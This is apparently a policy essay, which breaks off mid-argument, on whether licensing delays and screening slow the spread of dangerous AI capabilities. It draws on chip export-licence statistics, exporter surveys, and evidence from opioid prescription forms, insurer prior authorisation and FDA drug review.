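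Whether restricting access helps defenders depends partly on how much effort it diverts from defence. Suppose defenders have *B* months before a capability becomes widely available, and a rule adds *D* months but diverts a fraction *f* of the money and staff that would have gone into defence. If progress is proportional to both effort and time, the rule helps only if (1 − *f*)(*B* + *D*) exceeds *B*, or equivalently if *f* is less than *D*/(*B* + *D*). With a 12-month buffer and a six-month delay, the rule helps only if it diverts less than a third of the effort. If it fails after adding only two months, the limit falls to a seventh.

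The Stimson Center argues that such diversion is already happening, but doesn't estimate its size. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut shows that a government can restrict models while neglecting defence, but not that the restrictions caused the neglect.

Expectations about AI progress also affect the balance between resilience and restricted access. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI became superintelligent, and that open releases could then make AI harder to control. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and forecasters who expect much faster progress all support independent audits, more technical expertise in government and wider use of AI by defenders.

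### Whether mild controls escalate

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will respond to each new capability by demanding more power. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the Substack author thedavidsj raises a related concern about chips. He had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, and he accepts some of them, along with some customer checks. But he spent months looking for a technical way to detect only dangerous uses of chips while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He fears that whoever ran a much stricter system could use it to establish permanent authoritarian rule.

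In June 2026, US policy moved from a voluntary process to a ban in ten days. On June 2 the White House created a process for screening selected models for up to 30 days before release, and said this was not mandatory licensing. On June 12 it imposed the controls on Fable and Mythos. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) argues that the United States now had a licensing regime but didn't want to admit it. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

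The voluntary process may not have caused the ban. Officials used existing export-control powers after Amazon told them about a way round Fable's safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think governments overreact when they lack the staff and standards to assess a new danger. If so, a modest review process set up in advance could make a crackdown less likely. Governments have also retreated before. Court rulings and executive action ended US restrictions on encryption software, and Congress narrowed a 1995 proposal to criminalise sharing bomb-making information online.

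A government that wants to restrict a capability indefinitely must keep widening its controls as costs fall. A delay with a fixed end date avoids this, though officials may want to extend it if hospitals or water systems are still unprepared when it expires. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restrictions to state their limits in advance, including whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. Toner objects most strongly to nonproliferation strategies that last longer than a couple of years.

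## The case for fast and predictable licensing

Exporters and trade analysts object even to temporary delay. They accept that some sales should not happen. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade body, told BIS that export controls are "an important tool for safeguarding national security". Exporters want officials to refuse dangerous sales and approve the rest quickly, on a timetable sellers can plan around.

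Supporters of faster licensing start from how rarely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies an application. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS processed 37,943 applications that year, approving 85 percent, returning 13 percent without a decision and denying 2 percent. Most of the waiting therefore fell on sales that the government went on to allow.

Some customers will not wait for a US licence if a Japanese or Chinese company sells a comparable machine. The buyer then gets the technology anyway, without US licence conditions or end-use checks, and the American seller loses money it might have spent on research. BIS has conceded part of this argument. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), the official who then ran its licensing told senators that controls generally work less well on items widely available abroad, particularly items that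 China also makes.

Unpredictability can drive customers away even while they hold a licence. In *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), the commentator Imran Khalid gives the example of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers with factories in China. In 2023 the United States let them import American chipmaking tools without a licence for each shipment. It revoked that status in 2025 and did not replace it with annual licences until December. By August 2026 both companies were testing Chinese tools, partly in case they could no longer get American spare parts.

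Exporters can also point to a time when BIS came close to the fast, predictable licensing they want. Kendler (2024) testified that applications for China took about 92 days on average in 2023, while all others took about 31, down from 43 the year before. Officials had therefore sped up ordinary cases without hurrying the sensitive ones. In April 2024 BIS also removed nearly all the remaining list-based licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Kendler said such changes freed staff for riskier transactions.

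CSIS's proposed remedies follow the same logic. It calls for more staff and enforced deadlines. It also wants career staff to decide routine cases, and it wants applicants to get an explanation when a policy decision is holding up their applications.

### What exporters report

CSIS ran its survey from January to March 2026 through three trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association. It asked for one response per company, from the head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role. Of the 41 people who started the survey, 31 gave substantive answers, and about two-thirds of their firms were in the semiconductor industry.

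Fifty-six percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported averages of 300 to 390 days. Only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day legal deadline. Fifty-four percent had lost business or contracts because of the delays, and 62 percent said their customer relationships had suffered.

The 20 firms that listed China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other seven. With only seven firms in the second group, the 135-day median is one firm's answer. If the same 27 firms answered the general question about review times, the headline figure of 56 percent represents 15 companies.

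Among firms that put a value on their delayed exports, 76 percent reported more than $10 million. One reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier that may reflect a whole product line. For comparison, all US exports under BIS licences came to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023.

A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, had 31 respondents, mostly in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66 percent had licences pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration.

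The council reported that 82 percent of companies had pending licences for items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. For 64 percent, both Chinese and other foreign suppliers offered one. Seventy-three percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and 55 percent said they had lost sales to other foreign competitors.

The 82 percent is a share of companies, but Khalid reads it as a share of pending applications and concludes that four out of five merely help China's suppliers. A company with one replaceable product may have ten applications pending for products that nobody else makes. The number of companies is probably small too. Zheng doesn't say how many answered this question, but every percentage in that part of the survey is a multiple of one-eleventh. If 11 companies answered, the 82 percent is nine of them.

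Both groups of respondents had reasons to complain. CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, and neither organisation could check the losses against company accounts. The surveys are good evidence that some large exporters wait a very long time, but they can't show how common such waits are.

Exporters that knew about foreign licensing told CSIS that most allied countries finish licensing within 60 days, compared with six to 12 months or longer in the United States. Official British figures give this claim some support. The *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* records that officials completed 60 percent of 15,464 standard applications within 20 working days, or about four weeks. That was below their 70 percent target, and the other 40 percent could have taken much longer.

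### Why the waiting times differ

Exporters often compare their own waits with the 38-day average that the Bureau of Industry and Security reported for fiscal 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives later averages. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* includes a figure that the Semiconductor Industry Association compiled from its members, but these numbers measure different things.

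| Wait in days | What the figure covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Average for all applications BIS processed | Fiscal 2023 |
| 92 and 31 | Averages for China and for everywhere else | Calendar 2023 |
| 60 | Average for all applications BIS processed | Calendar 2024 |
| 62 | Average for all applications BIS processed | Calendar 2025 |
| 76 | Average for association members' chip licences to allied countries | First half of 2025 |
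| 210 and 135 | Medians of firms' own averages, with and without China as a primary market | Reported in early 2026 |

The two sets of figures for 2023 are consistent. Applications for China, about 11 percent of the total, took an average of 92 days and the rest took 31, which gives an overall average of 38 days. That average is a poor guide to how long chip applications take, because nearly half the applications in fiscal 2023 were for firearms or military items such as aircraft parts.

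The official average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of its increase came before 2025. Yet 78 percent of the firms in the CSIS survey said reviews had lengthened over the previous 12 months. Both can be true if chip licences slowed while other licences sped up. The official average also leaves out applications still pending at BIS. If officials decide eight applications in 40 days each and hold two for a year, the average stays at 40 days until they decide the last two.

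The surveys also give more weight to slow cases from small applicants. CSIS counts each firm once, whether it files three applications a year or 300, while BIS counts each application once. A few firms with difficult products can therefore report waits of 300 days without moving the national average much.

The 76-day wait is roughly double the 2023 average, but the two figures may cover different kinds of exports. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips going to allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the association's figure covers unusually sensitive exports, and a fair comparison would use the 2023 wait for those same exports.

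Longer reviews for China probably don't explain the whole increase since 2023. If China still made up 11 percent of applications in 2025 and reviews for other countries still averaged 31 days, reviews for China would have had to average about 313 days to raise the overall average to 62. That number would be lower if China's share had grown, but the 2025 report gives no breakdown by country.

These figures also omit the time that some firms spend before applying. BIS is allowed 14 days to tell a manufacturer which control category a product belongs to, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average.

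### When a lost sale is still a delay

A sale lost to a rival harms the American seller, but it may still slow the buyer down, because the rival's machine may arrive later, break down more often or do less work. It is the exporters who call the substitutes "comparable", and they have a commercial reason to do so when they ask for a licence. Samsung and SK Hynix had not decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale, which suggests that switching takes time even for expert buyers.

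The long queues also suggest that some customers cannot immediately get an equally good product elsewhere, since few would otherwise keep an order open for a year or more. Some of the applications pending for one to two years may be ones that exporters never withdrew, but others probably belong to customers who still prefer the American product and are waiting for it. A supporter of friction would want this delay if those customers were dangerous.

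A buyer who switches from an American supplier to a Dutch or Japanese one may face delays there as well. In the CSIS survey, 43 percent of respondents said their competitors did not face comparable controls, but 39 percent said they did.

The high approval rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kendler told senators that companies generally don't apply for licences they expect BIS to deny, so the dangerous sales that a rule prevents may never appear among the refusals. Applications for China fell by 26 percent in 2022 and another 11 percent in 2023. Officials denied or returned about 30 percent of the China applications they received in 2023, twice the rate for all applications in fiscal 2023. Closer scrutiny of China coincided with more refusals, but the figures don't show whether officials needed 92 days to find the bad cases.

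Long waits for licences to export to China may also be deliberate. Kendler said BIS put thorough review ahead of speed. Her successors granted only 16 new licences to companies on the main US trade blacklist in the last nine months of 2025. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage until the agency's leaders settled their policy. If those leaders intended to keep the goods out of China, the hold worked as an unannounced refusal. An open refusal would still be better for an exporter, which could then contest the decision or give up on the customer.

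Faster licensing would shorten the delay that friction is meant to create, but predictable licensing need not, because a government could announce that every application in a certain category will take six months. Meghan Harris, a former Commerce and National Security Council official, said in a story carried by Marine Link that "delays and unpredictability put us at an unnecessary disadvantage." A fixed timeline would remove only the unpredictability. It would also help buyers, who could order from a rival on the first day if six months was too long.

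Neither survey measures how licensing affects the spread of dangerous AI. The respondents sell many kinds of goods, mostly to established companies rather than terrorists or criminals. A lost or delayed sale of medical equipment, for example, neither brings anyone closer to a dangerous model nor protects anyone from one.

### What data would distinguish lost trade from successful delay

Suppose American companies apply in January to sell a similar machine to each of three factories, and BIS approves all three sales in July. The first factory buys an equally good machine from a rival in February. The second buys a rival's machine in April that does half as much work. The third waits for the American machine. A survey would record two lost sales and one delayed sale. But the rule set the first factory back by only a month, while in July the second still has only half the capacity it wanted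 and the third has gone six months without a machine.

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to know what each buyer bought next, when the product started working and how well it performed. They would also need to compare these buyers with similar ones that did not need a licence, because some orders fall through for other reasons.

A new rule may provide such a comparison. From November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Researchers could compare how quickly exempt and non-exempt companies expand their data centres in those countries before and after the rule, and which chips they install. They would have to allow for other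 differences between the companies, such as how easily each can raise money.

Even basic licensing statistics are incomplete. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed, and requested the missing annual report for 2024. Both numbers are needed because a fall in processed applications can mean either less demand or a growing backlog. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, while other sources said that processed licences fell by about 25 percent. If both figures are right and officials were keeping up with applications in 2024, the backlog grew in 2025.

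Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes a law that requires annual reports to Congress on licensing for certain end users and countries. A House bill, H.R. 8289, would go further. According to the text on Congress Docket, it would require BIS to report quarterly on the average and median processing times for the items it covers, broken down by destination and control category, and on how many applications were on hold. Those figures would show whether slow reviews are concentrated on China and on sensitive goods, or whether routine sales to allies are slow too.

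The quarterly reports would still not show what the buyer did after a sale fell through, or how many companies never applied. Exporters could supply some of this information, since they often learn which competitor won an order. When a company withdrew an application because its customer had chosen another supplier, BIS could ask for the competitor's name, the product and the delivery date.

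## Whether paperwork and review time change adoption: evidence from medicines

Export licensing data rarely show what a delayed buyer did next. Medicines provide better evidence because governments count prescriptions, pill sales and deaths, and neighbouring states and countries often regulate the same drug differently.

A drug company meets friction at three points. Before approval, it must run clinical trials, which usually take years but show whether the drug works and what harm it does. It then waits while a regulator reviews the results. Reviewers catch some errors, but six months in a queue before review produces no new information. After approval, doctors may have to fill in a form or get permission each time they prescribe the drug. An export licence mostly resembles the wait and the prescription form. Testing an AI model before its release is closer to a trial, since it may reveal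 an unknown danger.

### Three-copy prescriptions and OxyContin

In January 1996 Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, throughout the United States. Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on a state-issued three-copy form. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency, which looked for irregular prescribing.

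Doctors in these "triplicate" states could prescribe OxyContin without anyone's permission, but they had to buy the forms and store their copies for years, and many never bothered. In 2001 only 57.6 percent of California's physicians requested the forms, so the rest could not prescribe the drugs that required them.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared these five states with the rest of the country. In 2000, the other states received over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person. In 1996, four of the five triplicate states were among the five states with the fewest OxyContin prescriptions per person under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The exception was Idaho, which was already replacing its three-copy form with a two-copy one.

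Sales per person of hydrocodone, a similar opioid, were nearly identical in the two groups of states. The law put most hydrocodone products in a less strict category at the time, so doctors could prescribe them without the special form. This suggests that people in the triplicate states did not simply want fewer painkillers.

### How the forms changed Purdue's plans

Alpert and colleagues obtained Purdue's launch plan, focus-group research and budgets through public records requests to Florida, Washington and West Virginia, which had investigated or sued the company. Doctors in the focus groups disliked the extra work the forms required and feared that officials would question their judgement. Purdue's research found that the forms had already changed what doctors prescribed. In New Jersey, which had no such form, surgeons and primary care doctors used Percocet and Percodan, two older oxycodone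 drugs, more than any other narcotic. In Texas, which required the form, most doctors prescribed drugs of that class fewer than five times a year.

The focus-group report predicted that doctors in triplicate states would write too few OxyContin prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort. It recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Purdue's 1999 budget also included $750,000 to influence regulation in the triplicate states.

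Alpert and colleagues have no state-by-state figures for Purdue's launch spending, so they cannot confirm that its sales representatives followed the recommendation. Their later figures show that from 2013 to 2016 doctors in the other states received 44 to 71 percent more per resident in meals, travel and other payments related to OxyContin than doctors in the former triplicate states. The last triplicate programme had ended by 2004, but Purdue's representatives concentrated on the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, and most of those doctors were in states where the company had marketed heavily from the start.

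### The effect on overdose deaths

Before 1996 the triplicate states had higher overdose death rates than the other states, but the two groups had similar trends. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared how much the rate changed in each group. If the death rate went from *N*₁ before OxyContin's launch to *N*₂ after it in the other states, and from *T*₁ to *T*₂ in the triplicate states, the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin is (*N*₂ − *N*₁) − (*T*₂ − *T*₁). The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups and any national change that affected both equally. The estimate is correct only if the trends would have stayed parallel without OxyContin.

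| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31 percent |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68 percent |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76 percent |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017, and 45 percent fewer involving opioids, if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived. The researchers did not estimate how much pain relief patients in the triplicate states went without, so these figures do not show the forms' net effect on patients.

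### Rival explanations

Indiana and Michigan help show whether the forms worked by making doctors permanently cautious or by deterring Purdue's marketing. Both states had required three-copy forms but abandoned them in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. In 1995 their doctors still prescribed as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states, yet overdose deaths in Indiana and Michigan then grew almost exactly as they did in states that had never required the forms. Alpert and colleagues conclude that Purdue's marketing explains most of the lasting gap. If so, the forms protected a state mainly because they were in force when the company chose where to sell.

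California, Texas, New York and Illinois are among the largest states, so Alpert and colleagues compared them with the four largest non-triplicate states. They also repeated the comparison using only urban counties. The gap remained in both cases. It also remained when they compared the triplicate states with states that monitored prescriptions in other ways, and when they accounted for later opioid policies.

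Economic decline could have raised deaths in some states more than others, but suicides, alcohol-related liver deaths and cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern as overdoses. Alpert and colleagues also tried every other combination of five states, and none had overdose growth as low in all three periods.

The estimates for the most recent years deserve more caution because fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, reached different parts of the country at different times, and three of the five triplicate states are in the West or South. The results held when Alpert and colleagues allowed each census region to have its own trend, but those regions are large. With only five triplicate states, something else those states share could still explain part of the gap.

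### The dispute over generic oxycodone

The most direct challenge concerns the period after August 2010, when Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and misuse. Heroin deaths then rose. Earlier research had concluded that OxyContin users switched to heroin, and Alpert and colleagues use this to explain why the gap between the states kept growing.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) reached a different conclusion using court-released records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014. By 2006, OxyContin made up only 18 percent of all oxycodone by weight. When the new version arrived, many users switched to generic oxycodone, which they could still crush. Zhang and Guth estimate that generic pills replaced 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose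 in places with more exposure to generic oxycodone, and exposure to OxyContin did not predict the increase. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of their analysis, they reproduced the earlier result.

Zhang and Guth's evidence makes it harder to blame OxyContin alone for two decades of deaths, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison of states. Generic oxycodone also required the three-copy form, and Alpert and colleagues found a larger gap between states in total oxycodone sales than in OxyContin sales. They attribute this to Purdue's promotion of strong opioids in general, though Zhang and Guth's figures suggest that other manufacturers could have played a larger part.

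Reformulation made one product harder to misuse but left close substitutes alone, so users switched to them. The forms instead applied to a whole legal category of drugs. Hydrocodone was outside that category, but its sales were no higher in the triplicate states than elsewhere, so there is little sign that doctors there prescribed it in place of oxycodone.

Later research supports the link between marketing and deaths. Arteaga and Barone (2022) used a different source of variation, Purdue's initial focus on the market for cancer pain, which made its early promotion vary from place to place. The areas Purdue targeted went on to have more prescription opioids and more overdose deaths. Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, extended the triplicate comparison to 2020 and found lasting effects across demographic groups. Powell was on the original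 team, so he was checking a result he helped produce. He also leaves open the possibility that economic and social conditions increased the demand for opioids.

### Hassle and surveillance

A three-copy form takes up a doctor's time and also tells the state what the doctor prescribed. Evidence from Kentucky helps separate these two effects. From July 2012, the state required doctors to look up a patient in a database before prescribing controlled drugs. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, found that the hassle of checking reduced opioid prescribing broadly, even to patients who had not taken opioids before. A search is unlikely to reveal a history of misuse in such patients, so the time it takes more plausibly explains the drop. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, hassle caused most of the fall in prescribing.

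Databases that doctors could ignore have a weaker record. The scoping review *Evaluating the impact of prescription drug monitoring program implementation* includes a study covering 1999 to 2005 that found no significant difference in overdose deaths between states with and without monitoring programmes. Other studies in the review found that opioid misuse grew more slowly in states with programmes. Large differences in what the programmes required may partly explain the disagreement. Alpert, Evans and colleagues note that compulsory checks reduced prescribing, whereas voluntary ones had little effect.

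Kentucky's rule also shows a drawback of relying on hassle. The search takes as long for a patient in severe pain as for someone collecting pills from several doctors. If doctors respond to the time the search takes and not to what they learn from it, they may prescribe less to both.

### What insurers' paperwork deters

American health insurers often refuse to pay for a drug until the doctor fills in a form explaining why the patient needs it. This procedure, called prior authorisation, usually takes one to five business days. Its effect is hard to measure by comparing patients of different insurers, because people who expect to need an expensive drug may choose an insurer that makes it easy to get.

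*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studies patients who did not choose their drug insurance plan. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, offers drug insurance through private plans and heavily subsidises it for people on low incomes. If their plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, and they don't pick another, the programme assigns them to one at random. The rules vary widely between plans. In New York in 2009, the subsidy fully covered nine plans. Six of them paid for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and two of those six required prior authorisation for it.

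About 91 percent of the patients stayed in the plan they were assigned, so Brot and colleagues could compare people in the same region and year who needed authorisation for a given drug with those who, effectively at random, did not. These patients paid almost nothing for medicines, so price could not explain the results.

Prior authorisation reduced use of a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who went without it took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Across all the restricted drugs, Brot and colleagues estimate that authorisation saved $96 per patient a year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, and added about $10 in paperwork costs. They based the paperwork figure on earlier estimates of the cost per application, so it is less certain than the fall in use.

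To reduce demand as much as the paperwork did, an insurer relying on price alone would have had to charge patients about $441 more per prescription, over ten times the cost of a year's paperwork. A government that judged a licence only by the hours needed to apply could badly underestimate how many people it would deter.

Two features of prior authorisation limit the comparison with licensing. Insurers refuse some requests, and a doctor who expects a refusal may not apply, so the 26.9 percent is the combined effect of paperwork and denial. The doctor also does the paperwork while the patient gets the benefit, so the doctor has much less reason to finish the form than an exporter that expects to earn millions of dollars from a sale.

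Brot and colleagues could not settle whether the savings were worthwhile, because the answer depends on which patients the forms deterred. They estimate that if the forms deterred only the patients who valued the drugs least, those patients would have paid $56 a year for the drugs they lost, less than the net saving of about $86. If the forms deterred patients at random, the estimate is $207, more than double the saving. The estimated health effects were too imprecise to help, since the data fit both serious harm and a significant benefit.

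They also simulated requiring authorisation for every drug that did not already need it. The extra paperwork would have cost more than it saved, because doctors would have had to apply for many patients who would have got the drug anyway. Insurers mostly required authorisation for expensive drugs with few users, where each application was more likely to change the decision.

In *Ban Prior Authorization*, Garden-Monheit and Freer argue that insurers now use the procedure to raise profits by denying care. They object more to the incentives than to the size of the average saving. An insurer keeps money when a patient gives up, so it has a reason to make the form harder than necessary.

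### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object to its safety within a set period. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait until the FDA explicitly approved it before selling it.

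In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the 1962 law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He also found little sign that ineffective drugs had been a large part of the market before the law, and concluded that patients had lost more from the missing new drugs than they had gained from avoiding ineffective ones.

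In the same year, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared drug introductions in the United States and Britain. Among the drugs that reached both countries between 1962 and 1971, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. His work made "drug lag" (the delay between a medicine's arrival in one country and in another) a political issue in Washington.

Critics pointed out that the number of new American drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that innovation also slowed abroad. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation accounts for a further halving, which is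 still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall. Britain was an imperfect comparison because it set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide.

A count of drugs also doesn't measure their value. Donald Kennedy, who headed the FDA in the late 1970s, argued that many of the medicines missing from the American market offered patients little that was new. Some were dangerous. Britain approved the heart drug practolol, for example, but the FDA never did, and British doctors later found that it could damage eyesight. But Wardell could name useful drugs for heart disease and asthma that Americans waited years for.

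The 1962 law is weak evidence about paperwork and queues because it made companies run larger trials as well as wait for a decision. Peltzman's estimate includes drugs that companies abandoned because the trials were too expensive and drugs that the trials showed to be useless, and a slower queue alone would not have stopped either group in the same way.

### User fees and review deadlines

A later reform comes closer to isolating the effect of review time. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a 1997 revision shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the target for priority drugs at six. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

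The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

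Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, asked whether the target dates had made decisions worse. They studied FDA approvals of new drugs since 1950 and found that, once the targets existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a target date as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. Drugs approved near the date were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning later.

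The FDA disputed this almost at once. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* (2008) that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff then wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result. In 2012, Daniel Carpenter and different co-authors used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

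Even the later result doesn't prove that haste caused the harm. Officials can approve a clearly good drug early, while a drug with doubtful results takes longer to assess and is more likely to reach the deadline. Such a drug might have caused harm even if the FDA had spent longer on it. The bunching is stronger evidence because it shows that deadlines force officials to make decisions, some of which probably needed more time.

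According to Harvard Magazine, critics of the 1992 law thought its fees would make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. The fees paid for the extra reviewers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of a larger staff.

### Why medicines reach some countries years late

The delay between a drug's launch in one country and its launch in another can be far longer than any regulator's review. Lanjouw (2005), in *Patents, Price Controls, and Access to New Drugs*, studied launches in 68 countries from 1982 to 2002. Companies sold fewer than half of the world's new drugs in any given country, and a drug often reached one country six or seven years after another.

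This lag has three parts. A company first takes time to apply in a country, or never applies. The regulator then reviews the application. Finally, the company may have to agree a price with the government or an insurer before patients can get the drug. Only the review is regulatory delay of the kind a licence queue would cause.

Much of the difference in launch times between countries comes from what a company expects to earn. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, examined the launches of 642 drugs in 76 countries. It found that price regulation delayed launches, while longer and broader patent rights and more profitable markets brought them forward. Countries choose their own policies, so a poor country with strict price rules might have had late launches anyway, but most of the results held when Cockburn and colleagues allowed for permanent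 differences between countries.

A patent lets one company stop others from selling a drug. Without that protection, a company that expects competitors to copy its product has less reason to pay for an application and a sales force in a small market. A rule that restricts who may sell can therefore speed up adoption if it makes selling more profitable.

Price controls can also cause delay beyond the country that imposes them. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005) followed 85 new drugs in 25 large markets and found that only 55 percent of the possible launches took place. Companies launched 73 of the drugs in the United States and 13 in Japan. They had a reason to hold drugs back from low-price countries, because other governments might demand the same price and traders might buy the drugs there and resell them elsewhere. *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (Kyle, 2007) found that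 companies delayed entry into countries with price controls, and that a drug launched in such a country was less likely to be launched in others.

In the European Union, a single approval covers most new medicines in every member country. In a survey published in 2023 by the European drug industry's trade body, the average wait between approval and availability was about 17 months, with national averages ranging from around four months in Germany to about two and a half years in Romania. Regulatory review can't explain that difference, because the two countries share the same approval. The industry blames national pricing and reimbursement procedures, while governments can point out that companies sometimes apply late in countries where they expect to earn little.

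Japan's regulator hired more staff and removed much of its review delay, cutting a standard review to about a year by the early 2010s. But in March 2023 the health ministry counted 143 drugs available in the United States or Europe that were not approved in Japan. For 86 of them, nobody had started the development work needed for a Japanese application. Many came from small foreign companies. Faster review does not help when no company applies, although the cost of meeting Japan's requirements may be one reason companies do not apply.

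### What carries over to AI

The triplicate forms probably had such a large effect because Purdue could sell elsewhere. A company with a limited sales force or supply of chips may likewise send its staff and stock to countries where it doesn't need a licence. Some exporters told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing sales with unpredictable timing. A modest hurdle could therefore slow adoption in one country while speeding it up in another.

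This matters less for proliferation. Purdue had to persuade doctors to prescribe a drug that many had never considered for ordinary pain, so its decision to stay away removed much of the demand. A group that already wants to build a weapon or break into a power grid does not need persuading. Friction that discourages the seller will mainly affect hospitals, firms and universities that were undecided about AI, unless the seller is also the attackers' only source.

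Medicines are also easier to supervise than most AI. Each new drug has an identifiable manufacturer, a licensed pharmacy that dispenses it and a doctor who could lose the right to practise. Advanced chips also have identifiable makers, and cloud companies can identify their customers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with either. In that case, a form for chip buyers would work like the reformulation of OxyContin, which made one source harder to use but left others available.

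Drug regulation supports testing AI models before release more strongly than it supports making companies wait. A trial delays a drug but produces evidence that doctors can use for decades. If a review of an AI model found a new way to attack hospital software, defenders would learn what to repair. If the company's application sat unread for the same months, attackers would still get the model later, but defenders would learn nothing from the delay.

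The lasting benefit in the triplicate states may also be hard to repeat with AI. Opioid addiction keeps demand high for years, and Purdue kept returning to the doctors who already prescribed the most, so an early difference between states grew. AI suppliers may likewise favour the countries where they first built data centres. But someone who never became addicted in 1998 may never need the drug, while a country or group that misses this year's chips can buy better ones later.

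## Whom screening stops: evidence from DNA synthesis and pathogen research

Paperwork deters some people, but a government that uses it against attackers needs those people to be the attackers. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), a paper about welfare by the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, explains when a hurdle deters the intended people. Officials who can't tell which applicants are poor can make a benefit tedious to claim, for example by making everyone queue. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such a hurdle an ordeal. People with well-paid work lose more earnings by queuing, so those who stay in the queue are more likely to need the money.

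Ordeals are harder to use against attackers. A queue for a small benefit separates poor people from comfortable people partly because comfortable people usually want the benefit less. An attacker, however, may want a dangerous item more than any honest buyer does. If an applicant values the item at *v* and the burden of getting past the hurdle is *c*, the applicant continues only when *v* is greater than *c*. A hurdle therefore sorts perfectly only if *c* exceeds *v* for the attacker and stays below *v* for the honest buyer.

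Suppose a university laboratory values an order of DNA at $5,000 and an attacker values the same order at $20,000.

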